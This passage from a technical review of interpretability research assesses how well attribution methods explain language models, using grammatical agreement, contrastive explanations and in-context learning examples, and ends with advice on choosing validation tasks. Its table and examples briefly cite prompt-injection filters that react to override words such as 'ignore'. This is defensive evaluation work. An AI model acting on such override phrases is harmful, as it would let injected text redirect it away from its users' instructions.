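| Random word | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE is first or joint first in the first three columns, but on agreement it does worse than always pointing to the last word. Masking one word does comparatively better on agreement than in the first three columns. LIMSSE also had the best or joint-best match with the words people marked on all five networks, so a developer who chose by plausibility would have picked a method that fails on agreement. LIMSSE probably fails there because its excerpts are too short to connect a verb to a distant subject. In a sentence whose subject was "information", it highlighted singular nouns whatever their role.

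The last-word baseline also shows how easy the test is, since the subject comes immediately before the verb in two-thirds (0.66) of the sentences. LRP scored 0.90, so even if it found all of those subjects, it also found at least (0.90 − 0.66)/0.34, or 71 per cent, of the others. LIMSSE scored 0.62, which could come entirely from the easy sentences.

### Why "are" rather than "is"?

A language model predicts each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and an ordinary attribution mixes together the reasons for preferring that word to all the others. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word of the prompt, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why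 it is "barking" rather than "walking".

Contrastive explanations attribute the difference between two possible outputs. With *q* for the model's score for a next word, contrastive gradient times input is

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i}\bigl[q(\text{are}) - q(\text{is})\bigr] \cdot x_i$$

which equals the ordinary score for "are" minus the ordinary score for "is". Some invented numbers show the effect.

| Word | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Contrastive score |
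|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| to | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| cabinet | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

"Cabinet" scores highest for "are" because a verb often follows a noun, but this pattern supports "is" equally. Subtracting the scores for "is" from those for "are" removes the shared part, and "keys" then scores highest.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one or a few words, and only one is grammatical. A parser identified the subject. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the subject's position in the ranking, so a method that always ranks the subject first scores 1. The table shows GPT-2's results on sentences with an attractor, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", and without one, such as "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald".

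| Method | Attractor, ordinary | Attractor, contrastive | No attractor, ordinary | No attractor, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.946 | 0.909 |
| Gradient times input | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| Erasing one word | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.718 | 0.836 |
| Random scores | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

On sentences with an attractor, two of the three ordinary methods do worse than random scores. All three improve when made contrastive, although erasure then only just beats random. Sentences without an attractor are nearly useless as a test because they have so few words before the verb that random scores reach 0.853.

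Ten graduate students also tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, they were right only 52 per cent of the time even with contrastive explanations, which is close to chance.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used contrastive explanations on a harder set of about 28,800 Wikipedia sentences, each with at least one attractor. They counted only correct predictions. The table gives the share of sentences in which part of the subject was among the two top-scored tokens. AttnLRP is a variant of LRP that also passes relevance through the attention weights, which LRP treats as constants. ALTI-Logit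 tracks how attention layers mix information between tokens. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

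The gradient norm ties for first place on BERT, where it also did well at finding planted tokens, but it barely beats random scores on Llama. Arras and colleagues cannot explain why the ranking changes so much between model families.

They also found a mistake in an earlier benchmark, which had marked the first subject in each sentence even when that subject belonged to another verb. With GPT-2, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank was about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the new one. An automatic answer key saves annotation work, but errors in it can matter as much as the choice of method.

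### Agreement in number and gender

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the test to pronouns. After "The bride examined the son for injuries because", a language model might continue with "she" or "he". Readers find both natural, so neither is the correct answer, but an explanation of "she" should score "bride" above "son". A method passes if it scores at least one noun of the predicted gender above every noun of the other gender. The verb test works the same way with singular and plural nouns.

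A model's choice of verb also depends on meaning. In "At the polling station people vote", the words "polling station" help explain why the verb is "vote" rather than "sing". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with one trained to predict only number or gender. This serves the same purpose as a contrastive explanation, but the attribution describes a slightly altered model.

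They use these pass rates to measure plausibility, and consistency to measure faithfulness. Input consistency is the correlation between a method's scores before and after swapping nouns for others of the same kind, such as "bride" for "aunt". Model consistency is the correlation between a method's scores for a model and its scores for a smaller model trained to imitate the first. The results below are for sentences like the one about the bride for which the model predicted a feminine pronoun. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

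| Model and method | Pass rate | Input consistency | Model consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

On the LSTM, SmoothGrad nearly always favours the noun that grammar requires, but its scores have almost nothing in common with those for the smaller copy. This mismatch could be a fault in SmoothGrad, or the copy may reach the same answers differently. High consistency would not show that a method is faithful either, because a method that scored words only by their position would get a perfect 1 on both consistency measures without using the model.

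### What grammar requires and what a model uses

Grammar determines which word *should* control the verb's form. If an attribution method highlights a different word, the method may be wrong, or the model may have used that word. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) raises this problem for any network whose workings are unknown. A test that always counts the mismatch as the method's error measures agreement with a grammarian, which is a form of plausibility.

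Some cases show the concern is realistic. Poerner and colleagues mention "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a good clue to the plural, but a method that points to it is not credited with a hit. Ding and Koehn give a sentence that begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three attribution methods pointed to a singular noun other than the subject "fact". The methods may all have been wrong, or the model may have used the wrong noun to get the right answer.

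Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a more systematic gap. They split an LSTM's internal state into the part that came from a chosen word and the rest. In sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", the plural verb depended strongly on the subject. Singular verbs did not, because the network's fixed parameters already favoured the singular. If so, a faithful method would give a singular subject little credit and so fail the agreement test. But this evidence is not independent, because it comes from an attribution method.

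The best reply to the objection is the models' accuracy on sentences with attractors. A model that followed the nearest noun would get every such sentence wrong. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, Linzen and colleagues' LSTM was wrong 5 to 7 per cent of the time, while networks that saw only the nouns were wrong 40 to 46 per cent. Even with four attractors, the LSTM's error rate was below 18 per cent. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) makes the same argument from this result. The six models that Arras and colleagues used were 92 to 97 per cent accurate on sentences that all had attractors, so none of them can have followed the nearest noun in more than 8 per cent of cases.

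This rules out one wrong rule, but others remain.

| Beginning of sentence | Subject | Nearest noun | First noun | Opposite of nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are | is |

The "opposite" rule works as well as the correct one in the middle two rows, which have attractors. It fails on ordinary sentences, so a test needs both kinds of sentence. The first-noun rule gives the right answer in all four rows and fails only on sentences such as "In the rooms, the key to the cabinet is". Attractors still cause extra errors in language models. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests these errors may mean that the models rely on specific patterns rather than a general rule. Length alone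 seems a less effective way to make sentences hard. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) found that distance between subject and verb did not hurt the performance of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

Changing the subject and leaving the attractor alone tests the subject's role directly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses pairs such as "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias". If the model's preferred verb flips, the change in wording caused it. But "these" also marks the plural, so this pair cannot show whether the model relied on the noun or the word before it. A pair such as "the key" and "the keys" would avoid this problem because only the noun changes.

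Even with a clean swap, replacing the subject and deleting it can give different results. If the model answers "is" by default, changing "key" to "keys" flips the answer, but deleting "key" may not. Deleting words likewise could not reveal that a beer-review model answered Negative whenever "the" was missing. The subject can therefore matter under replacement but not under deletion, so researchers have to specify which one the test uses to define importance.

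Hao avoided the uncertainty by setting the weights of LSTMs by hand. One task resembles agreement. Given "[([]", the network must predict ")" to match the last unclosed bracket, ignoring the closed pair after it. Other networks detected letter sequences or compared the counts of two letters. The networks solved their tasks perfectly, but all five attribution methods tested, including LRP and integrated gradients, produced some wrong heat maps. LRP sometimes returned zeros because of rounding. Such extreme hand-set weights may cause failures that would not occur in trained models, so the results are stronger evidence that the methods can fail than that they usually do.

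### Perplexity on minimal pairs

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tried to check a model's reasons without attribution methods. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so unexpected tokens have high perplexity. They put each pair of sentences, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", into a prompt that labelled one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They then swapped the two sentences, so that the labels were wrong, and recorded how each token's perplexity changed.

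If a model responds to the grammar, the change should be concentrated on the words that differ, here "herself" and "himself", which they call pivotal tokens. With $\Delta_i$ for the change at token *i*, their simpler measure is

$$\text{plain proportion} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{pivotal}} |\Delta_i|}{\sum_{i} |\Delta_i|}$$

A second, normalised measure keeps the sign of each change, averages the pivotal tokens' shares and subtracts the median share of all tokens. The paper tested Gemma 3, Mistral, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The tests covered pronoun gender, whether a noun was a living thing, ambiguity and stereotypes, but not subject-verb agreement.

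Pivotal tokens mattered more than other tokens, but by the normalised measure they explained at most 50 per cent of the change on the two BLiMP tasks. High accuracy was not associated with a high plain proportion. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected linguistic ones.

The 50 per cent limit may come from the formula. Suppose "himself" accounts for 70 per cent of the change, "herself" for 30 per cent and everything else for none. The plain proportion is 1, but the average share is 0.5, and no other split between the two tokens can raise it. The control task also suggests this, because the normalised measure still peaked at around 0.5 to 0.6 on nonsense sentences in which only one real word mattered. Prins and colleagues attribute that result to unstable probabilities for nonsense words. The plain proportion does not have the 50 per cent limit.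 It also fell short of 1, but every small fluctuation elsewhere in the prompt lowers it.

A token's low probability also doesn't show what caused it. The pivotal tokens are "herself" and "himself", and "Katherine" should decide between them. A model could give "himself" a low probability because of the name, or because "herself" is more common after "can't help". Replacing "Katherine" with "Robert" and checking whether "herself" becomes the unlikely token would distinguish the two explanations. It would also show directly whether the name has the effect that a contrastive attribution assigns to it.

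## Finding the example that fixes the rule in a language model's prompt

In the agreement test, the model has already learned the grammatical rule and has to find the word it applies to. Large language models can also learn a new rule from a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A user writes some worked examples followed by a question, and the model continues the pattern without further training. To explain the answer, an attribution method has to find the examples that mattered, so it scores whole examples instead of single tokens.

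*DETAIL*, a method from 2024, treats the language model as if it were fitting a smaller model to the examples and estimates how much each one influences the fit. Its scores can help order the examples better, but that doesn't show which example a particular answer depended on. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) introduces a test with a known answer. Most examples in each prompt fit two rules, and a single example fits only one of them.

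### An example that needs another example

In the add-or-multiply task, the model has to work out what happens to a string of letters.

| Line in the prompt | Add two letters | Double the letters |
|---|---|---|
| aa → aaaa | Fits | Fits |
| hh → hhhh | Fits | Fits |
| vvv → vvvvv | Fits | Does not fit |
| i → ? | iii | ii |

Only the third line rules out doubling, so the answer is "iii". In half of the prompts, doubling is correct instead and the third line reads "vvv → vvvvvv". That line isn't enough to identify the rule, because going from three letters to six also fits "add three", which would make the answer "iiii". Either "aa → aaaa" or "hh → hhhh" rules out adding three, so the model needs one of these ordinary examples, but it doesn't matter which. In the addition version, the third line is enough by itself, because no whole-number multiplication turns three letters into five.

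Suppose a prompt has ten examples, and a model can answer only if it sees the deciding example and at least one other. Leave-one-out gives the deciding example all the credit. Shapley values give it 90 per cent, because in one out of ten orders of adding the examples it comes first, and the model still can't answer until a second is added. The other nine share the remaining 10 per cent.

Ye and colleagues count how often a method ranks the deciding example first and how often it ranks it in the top two. They include the top-two score because the model also has to use another example. With ten examples, random choice scores 10 per cent on the first measure and 20 per cent on the second. The deciding example never comes first in the prompt, because the next example would then settle the rule for a model reading from left to right.

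### Six tasks and an odd one out

Five tasks have two competing rules. The sixth, associative recall, only requires the model to look up a value.

| Task | Rule A | Rule B | Deciding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Give the letter in a fixed position, such as the third | Give the letter that differs from the rest | k i k k → k or i |
| Add-or-multiply | Add a fixed number of letters | Multiply the number of letters | vvv → vvvvv or vvvvvv |
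| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city | like [animal] → True or False |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the first word is "the" | A [noun] [verb]-ing → True or False |
| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case | The [noun] was [adjective] → True or False |
| Associative recall | Repeat the value paired with the same key | – | g → 3, for the question "g →" |

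The researchers wrote 360 questions per task and used prompts with 10, 50 and 100 examples. They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters: three versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned nearly all the models on each task separately, using words and letters that were not in the test. After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B answered at least 98 per cent of the questions correctly on every task. It did no better than chance when given only the question, so it needed the examples.

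Edit distance is a baseline that doesn't use the model. It counts the character changes needed to turn each example into the question with its answer, and picks the example that needs the fewest. If it always found the deciding example, surface similarity would be enough to solve the task. It was fairly strong, though the gradient norm often beat it. On associative recall it should always succeed, because the right example is identical to the question with its answer.

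Edit distance does not check for a different giveaway, which is that the deciding example is unlike the *other examples*. In add-or-multiply, an ordinary example with *x* letters has to give the same result whether one adds *m* letters or multiplies by *n*:

$$x + m = nx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{m}{n-1}$$

With *m* and *n* both 2, every ordinary example must start with exactly two letters, so the deciding example is the only one of a different length. In the other four rule tasks, it is the only one in which the two features imply different answers. A method that tends to highlight unusual examples could therefore do well on these prompts regardless of what the model did. One could test this by fine-tuning a model only on prompts where doubling is correct. That model could ignore the deciding example, so a faithful method should no longer rank it first.

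### Why erasure misses the example half the time

Input erasure applies leave-one-out to whole examples by blocking the model's attention to each one in every layer. It generally did best but still often failed. Ye and colleagues consider its lead unsurprising because nobody can solve the tasks reliably without the deciding example. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, along with the model's accuracy when the deciding example is missing and Rule A is correct.

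| Task | Deciding example ranked first | Ranked in top two | Accuracy without it, Rule A correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 56.0% | 58.2% | 98.0% |
| Add-or-multiply | 92.2% | 93.1% | 34.5% |
| Verb-object | 50.3% | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| Tense-article | 50.0% | 52.5% | 98.0% |
| Pos-title | 51.1% | 59.0% | 68.5% |

In three of these tasks, the model almost always uses Rule A when the deciding example is missing. Deleting the example therefore changes the answer only when Rule B is correct, which is half of the time. Erasure should rank the example first in that half, plus up to 5 per cent more by luck, and it actually does so 50 to 56 per cent of the time on those tasks. The default to Rule A doesn't explain why erasure does far worse on pos-title than on add-or-multiply, since the model is roughly as undecided on both.

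Gemma 2 2B is almost always right whichever rule is correct, so swapping the deciding example for its other version would flip nearly every answer. As with a singular subject in the agreement test, replacing the example shows that it matters even when deleting it leaves the answer unchanged and erasure gives it no credit.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) describe a similar problem with reference passages. If a model already knows what a passage says, removing the passage may not affect the answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. They compared the rankings of passages before and after models learned the relevant material through fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical, for the four methods tested.

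Trinh and colleagues count this as unfaithful, which is fair if a high score is supposed to mean that the passage supports the answer. If it is supposed to mean that the model needed the passage, a low score is correct. Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes a prompt, so the new knowledge may not account for all of the disagreement.

### Gradients and larger models

Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues used contrastive scores for the other methods but not for integrated gradients. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because the results were very similar without contrastive scores.

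They suggest that the problem comes from the path between the baseline and the real prompt. The midpoint between a zero vector and the word "excellent" may resemble "good", but the midpoint between a zero vector and a prompt full of examples may represent a different task, or none. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that models trained to predict the next token never learn an input that means "no information here". In an example from *Jacobian Scopes*, a method based on integrated gradients gives too much weight to the beginning of the text and obscures the decisive word, "Columbia". Such a bias would hurt the method in Ye and colleagues' test, where the first example is never the right choice.

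Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models but better on longer prompts. For the four Gemma and Llama models with published correlations, the gradient norm's accuracy rose with the number of examples in 16 of 24 combinations of model and task, even though a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more examples. Each correlation rests on only three prompt lengths, so the individual figures mean little.

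No method worked reliably across tasks and models. All the methods struggled with verb-object, tense-article and pos-title, and some often failed even on associative recall. The recall failures are the most worrying because recall is nearly a trigger task. The key in the question appears in one example, and the model has to copy the value next to it.

To score an example, the researchers added up the scores of its tokens, which can favour long examples when no score is negative. "vvv → vvvvv" has eight letters and "aa → aaaa" has six, so a method that scored every letter equally would pick the deciding example just because it is longer. Taking each example's highest token score instead gave the same overall trend, so length is probably not the main reason for the results. The study did not test LIME or SHAP. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) looks for ways to estimate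 the effect of removing each passage with fewer runs of the model, which would reduce the computation that removal methods need.

### Asking the model

Ye and colleagues also asked each model to name the most helpful example. Larger models did this more accurately, especially on linear-or-distinct and associative recall. In all 24 combinations, accuracy fell as the number of examples in the prompt increased. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on associative recall fell by 90 percentage points.

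The request included the correct answer. For instance, it gave 6 as the answer for "they", and the model had to pick the example that helped most in reaching it. A person could solve this by looking for "they" in the list, without knowing how the model had answered. Larger models may do better just because they are better at such puzzles. Their choice of example is therefore evidence that the explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to how the model answered.

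The comparison may also understate what models can do, because the researchers did not try to improve the wording of the request and left out models trained to follow instructions. All six models are far behind current ones.

### What the right example leaves open

A method that ranks the deciding example first has found the evidence, but the model could have used it in several ways. In the verb-object task, the deciding example might be "like [animal] → True" and the question "love [city]", whose answer is False. In the printed templates for all three true-or-false tasks, the correct answer is the opposite of the deciding example's label. A model could therefore find the odd example and reverse its label without working out whether the verb or the object matters.

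Both strategies give the same answers and depend on the same example. A new question about liking an animal would distinguish them, because applying the rule gives True, the label in the deciding example, while reversing that label gives False.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, so the model may also have learned both candidate rules before it processed the prompt. It would then be selecting one of two familiar rules instead of inferring a new one. The researchers found similar patterns across methods in models without fine-tuning, although scores on the tasks with linguistic rules were fairly low.

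More recent studies have looked inside models for the comparison between examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied attention heads whose combined output represents the task. Adding this output to a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task. The study's prompts mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples. To illustrate, "cut → cut" fits both "copy the word" and "give the past tense", while "walk → walked" fits only the second rule.

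The researchers used a past-tense task with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. When they stopped the examples from exchanging information, the unambiguous ones received 32 per cent of the attention these heads gave to examples, about their share of the list. When later examples could draw on earlier ones, this rose to 61 per cent. Further experiments that switched parts of the attention mechanism separately showed that this shift in attention was usually the main reason the task representation improved. A score for each example could show that the unambiguous ones mattered, but not that their influence depended on information passing between examples.

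The location of the evidence within an example can also be misleading. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) finds that three models follow a rule implied by labelled examples less often when the inputs and labels stay in the prompt but no longer match up, so the rule comes from the pairing. Yet its direct effect on the answer is concentrated at the labels, with only a small part at the input positions. A heat map that highlighted only the labels could correctly show where the model stores the information, but a reader might wrongly conclude from it that the inputs didn't matter.

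Ye and colleagues left out questions that the models answered incorrectly, although mistakes are often what a developer wants to explain. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) offers a way to study them. The researchers had models infer an arithmetic operation from examples, and altered one example to follow a different operation. This lowered accuracy by up to 58 percentage points. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the altered example's operation in 81 per cent of cases for Qwen3 4B and 71 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B.

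In those cases, an attribution method should point to the altered example, so the same prompts could also test how well such methods explain errors. Jiao and colleagues instead examined the models' internal states. They found traces of both operations in the early and middle layers, but a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the late layers. Switching off a few attention heads improved performance by more than 10 per cent. An attribution method that pointed to the altered example would explain where the wrong operation came from, but not why that example outweighed as many as seven correct ones.

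## How to choose a task for validating an attribution method

The eight cases differ in how much a good or bad result shows about an attribution method.

| Case | How many tokens decide the label | How researchers know the answer | Would a keyword list find it? | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Often any one of several | Annotators mark words | Usually | The method agrees with people | The method is wrong, or the model uses other words |
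| Hate speech | Often one, sometimes the whole post | Annotators mark words | Often | The method agrees with people | The method is wrong, or the model uses other words |
| Attention weights | Often many, each enough alone | Researchers change the weights | Often | The answer depends on the weights | The weights matter little, or the evidence is redundant |
| Planted tokens | One or two | Researchers write the rule and train a comparison model | Only if it lists the invented tokens | The method finds this kind of token in this model | The method misses tokens the model used |
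| Beer reviews | Any of the articles | Researchers randomise the labels and tie the articles to them | No | The method finds evidence that people would ignore | The method misses tokens the model used |
| Prompt-injection filters | One in a biased filter, several in a good one | Researchers delete or swap the word | Yes | The method finds the word, but not how the filter uses it | The method is wrong, or the filter reacts to something else |
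| Grammatical agreement | One, the subject | Grammar, backed by accuracy on hard sentences | No | The method finds the word that a correct rule needs | The method is wrong, or the model uses another word |
| Rules in prompts | One example, sometimes with help from another | Researchers design the prompt | No, but an odd-one-out rule might | The method finds the evidence, but not the rule | The method is wrong, or the model has a default rule |

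A failure counts clearly against the method only for planted tokens and beer reviews, where the researchers wrote the rule and checked that the model had learned it. A pass means least for film reviews and hate speech, because a keyword list could pass too. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by taking five steps:

1. Measure how well a bag-of-words classifier solves the task.
2. Score a keyword list and random tokens alongside the attribution method.
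3. Change the supposed evidence and check that the model's answer changes.
4. Add texts that contain the trigger word but have a different label.
5. Repeat the test where the evidence is a combination of words, their order or a missing word.

### How far words alone go

If a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, does nearly as well as the model, the task does not require the model to combine words. An attribution method's success on that task is therefore no evidence that the method can handle combinations of words.

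In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this check on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal states. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B's state just before it answered a request and predicted whether the request needed outside information, whether it needed processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change something, for example by making a booking. The table shows how often each classifier got all three right. Guessing would succeed one time in eight on the ordinary requests.

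| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 requests with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short sequences of words and letters | 86.0% | 35.9% |

One misleading request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probes lead the bag of words by 11 percentage points on ordinary requests and by 22 on misleading ones. The probes therefore pick up something that the word-based classifiers miss, although their own 34-point drop on misleading requests suggests that misleading words affect them too. A test with only ordinary requests would have shown the smaller lead and missed the drop.

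The bag-of-words model still did well on one part of the misleading set. It was right on 79 per cent of the requests designed to mislead about whether they change something, compared with 44 per cent of those designed to mislead about processing. The researchers define whether a request changes something by its explicit verbs. In this way, a labelling rule can unintentionally make part of a task solvable from a few trigger words.

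This study tests probes, not attributions, so it doesn't show which words produced the internal states. A task can also be useful for testing attribution even if a bag-of-words classifier scores highly on it. The beer reviews are one of the best tests among the eight cases, although such a classifier could solve them perfectly by learning to distinguish "a" from "the". They work because a list of likely sentiment words would miss the articles, which is why the keyword list needs its own check.

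### Explanations that ignore the model's reasons

Researchers should finalize the keyword list before they see the attributions, and the list should highlight as many tokens as the method does. Highlighting the same number of random tokens shows how much of a score comes from the length of the highlight.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) includes a control called the "trivial explanation", which highlights the first tenth of a film review if the model answered Positive and the second tenth if it answered Negative. These highlights reveal the model's answer but not the reasons for it. They would still get a perfect score on any test in which someone uses the highlights to predict the model's answer.

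They avoided this by showing highlights only during training. They trained "student" models to imitate a sentiment classifier from its answers and highlights, then had the students predict the classifier's answers on new reviews without highlights. The BERT student learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words, while the recurrent student learned to predict the highlights as a second task.

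| Highlights used in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | Recurrent student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not help, which is true of the BERT student. With the recurrent student, however, the trivial explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 points and attention raised it by 7.0, though they do not mark the 6.3-point gain as statistically significant. If attention had been compared only with training without highlights, it would have looked very informative, even though much of its gain may come from having any second task to learn.

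They also asked 30 crowdworkers to predict the classifier's answers on new reviews, half of which it had misclassified. Workers who had studied attention highlights were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for workers who had studied random highlights. The difference was not statistically significant.

LIME ranked first on both erasure measures in this study but did little to help the BERT student. Pruthi and colleagues' explanation is that LIME uses texts with missing words, much like those in an erasure test. A method can therefore have an advantage on a test that resembles the way it computes its scores.

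Sarpong and Commey describe another easy check: replace the model's trained weights with random ones. If the attributions hardly change, they do not depend on what the model learned. A keyword list would fail this check because it ignores the weights. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an attribution can depend on the model and still misdescribe it.

### Checking that the model uses the evidence

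"Ground truth" can mean the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) bases its tests on the model's behaviour, because an explanation should reveal which cues the model relies on, whether they are good or bad. Zhang and colleagues warned that a model may not use even a planted feature.

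Changing a feature and running the model again shows how much that feature matters to the output. One such method was developed for computer-generated pictures of birds. To find out how much the wings matter, researchers generate the same bird without wings and record how far the model's output falls. Because the picture is synthetic, removing the wings leaves no hole or smudge for the model to react to. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, but not to text.

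Removing a word cleanly from text is difficult because the deletion can leave a broken sentence, such as "Can I this warning" in the prompt-injection case. Swapping a word for another of the same kind, such as "ignore" for "skip" or "key" for "keys", usually leaves a normal sentence. Validation should also include removing several pieces of evidence together, because removing one component at a time, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do, can miss redundant evidence.

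How a researcher changes the input also determines what "important" means. In the agreement case, replacing a singular subject could flip the verb when deleting it did not. Lee and colleagues calculate even the correct answers in their tests relative to a baseline input, usually zero. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting should guide such choices, and apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They find that the purpose of the notice justifies some parts of a bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons but does not settle others. A researcher should likewise decide what "important" means before choosing whether to delete the word, keep only that word or replace it.

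### Do the marked words settle the label?

Using a dataset with human rationales instead of the intervention is risky, because it is hard to tell whether the rationales are enough to settle the label. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They compared six datasets in which the marked words made up between 1 and 46 per cent of the text, and fine-tuned four small language models on each. They calculated sufficiency for the correct label instead of the predicted one.

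They expected rationales with scores near zero to be easier for a model to learn to identify and more useful in training, but found no reliable sign of either. Instead, some of the models tended to be more accurate on texts with high scores. On a dataset about recognising arguments, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo on another dataset, but only 1 for ModernBERT. They take high scores as a sign that the unmarked words affect the prediction.

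Part of this pattern follows from the formula, as some invented probabilities for a two-label task show.

| Correct label, full text | Correct label, marked words only | Sufficiency | Answer on the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Right |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | −0.65 | Wrong |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Right |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Wrong |

A text can have a large positive score only if the model gives the correct label a high probability on the full text, so the model will mostly classify high-scoring texts correctly. The last two rows also have the same score, although the marked words determine the label in only one of them. Anyone choosing a task by this measure needs both probabilities, not just their difference.

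In one dataset, HateXplain, the study compared rationales containing every word that any annotator had marked with rationales containing only the words that all of them had marked. The longer rationales had lower, and therefore better, sufficiency scores for all four models, and training on them helped more in most cases. Words that annotators disagree about may therefore carry useful evidence, though longer rationales also tend to score better because they leave out less of the text. Carton and colleagues found that these scores also depend on the model and even on the class, so a rationale that is enough for one model to predict the label may not be enough for another.

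### Triggers with a different label, and evidence beyond one word

After a word passes the intervention test, the next step is to find texts that contain it but have a different label. Examples are "not bad" for sentiment, harmless questions containing "ignore" for prompt-injection filters, and sentences with other nouns between the subject and verb for agreement. These texts can show whether the model relies on the word alone, and they prevent an attribution method from passing just because it always points to the usual trigger.

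Scores on texts in which the usual trigger word is misleading should be reported separately. Suppose a test set has 950 ordinary reviews and 50 of these misleading ones. A keyword list that gets all the ordinary reviews right and all the misleading ones wrong scores 95 per cent overall. An attribution method that handles both kinds might score 96 per cent, so the overall scores would hide nearly all of the difference between them.

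Researchers should choose harder versions of a test based on the claim they want to make. To use a method on phrases, they should first test it with planted pairs of words, since most methods that found one planted token missed many of the pairs. To test for order, they can swap the two words and check whether the method still finds both, though passing shows only that the method located the words.

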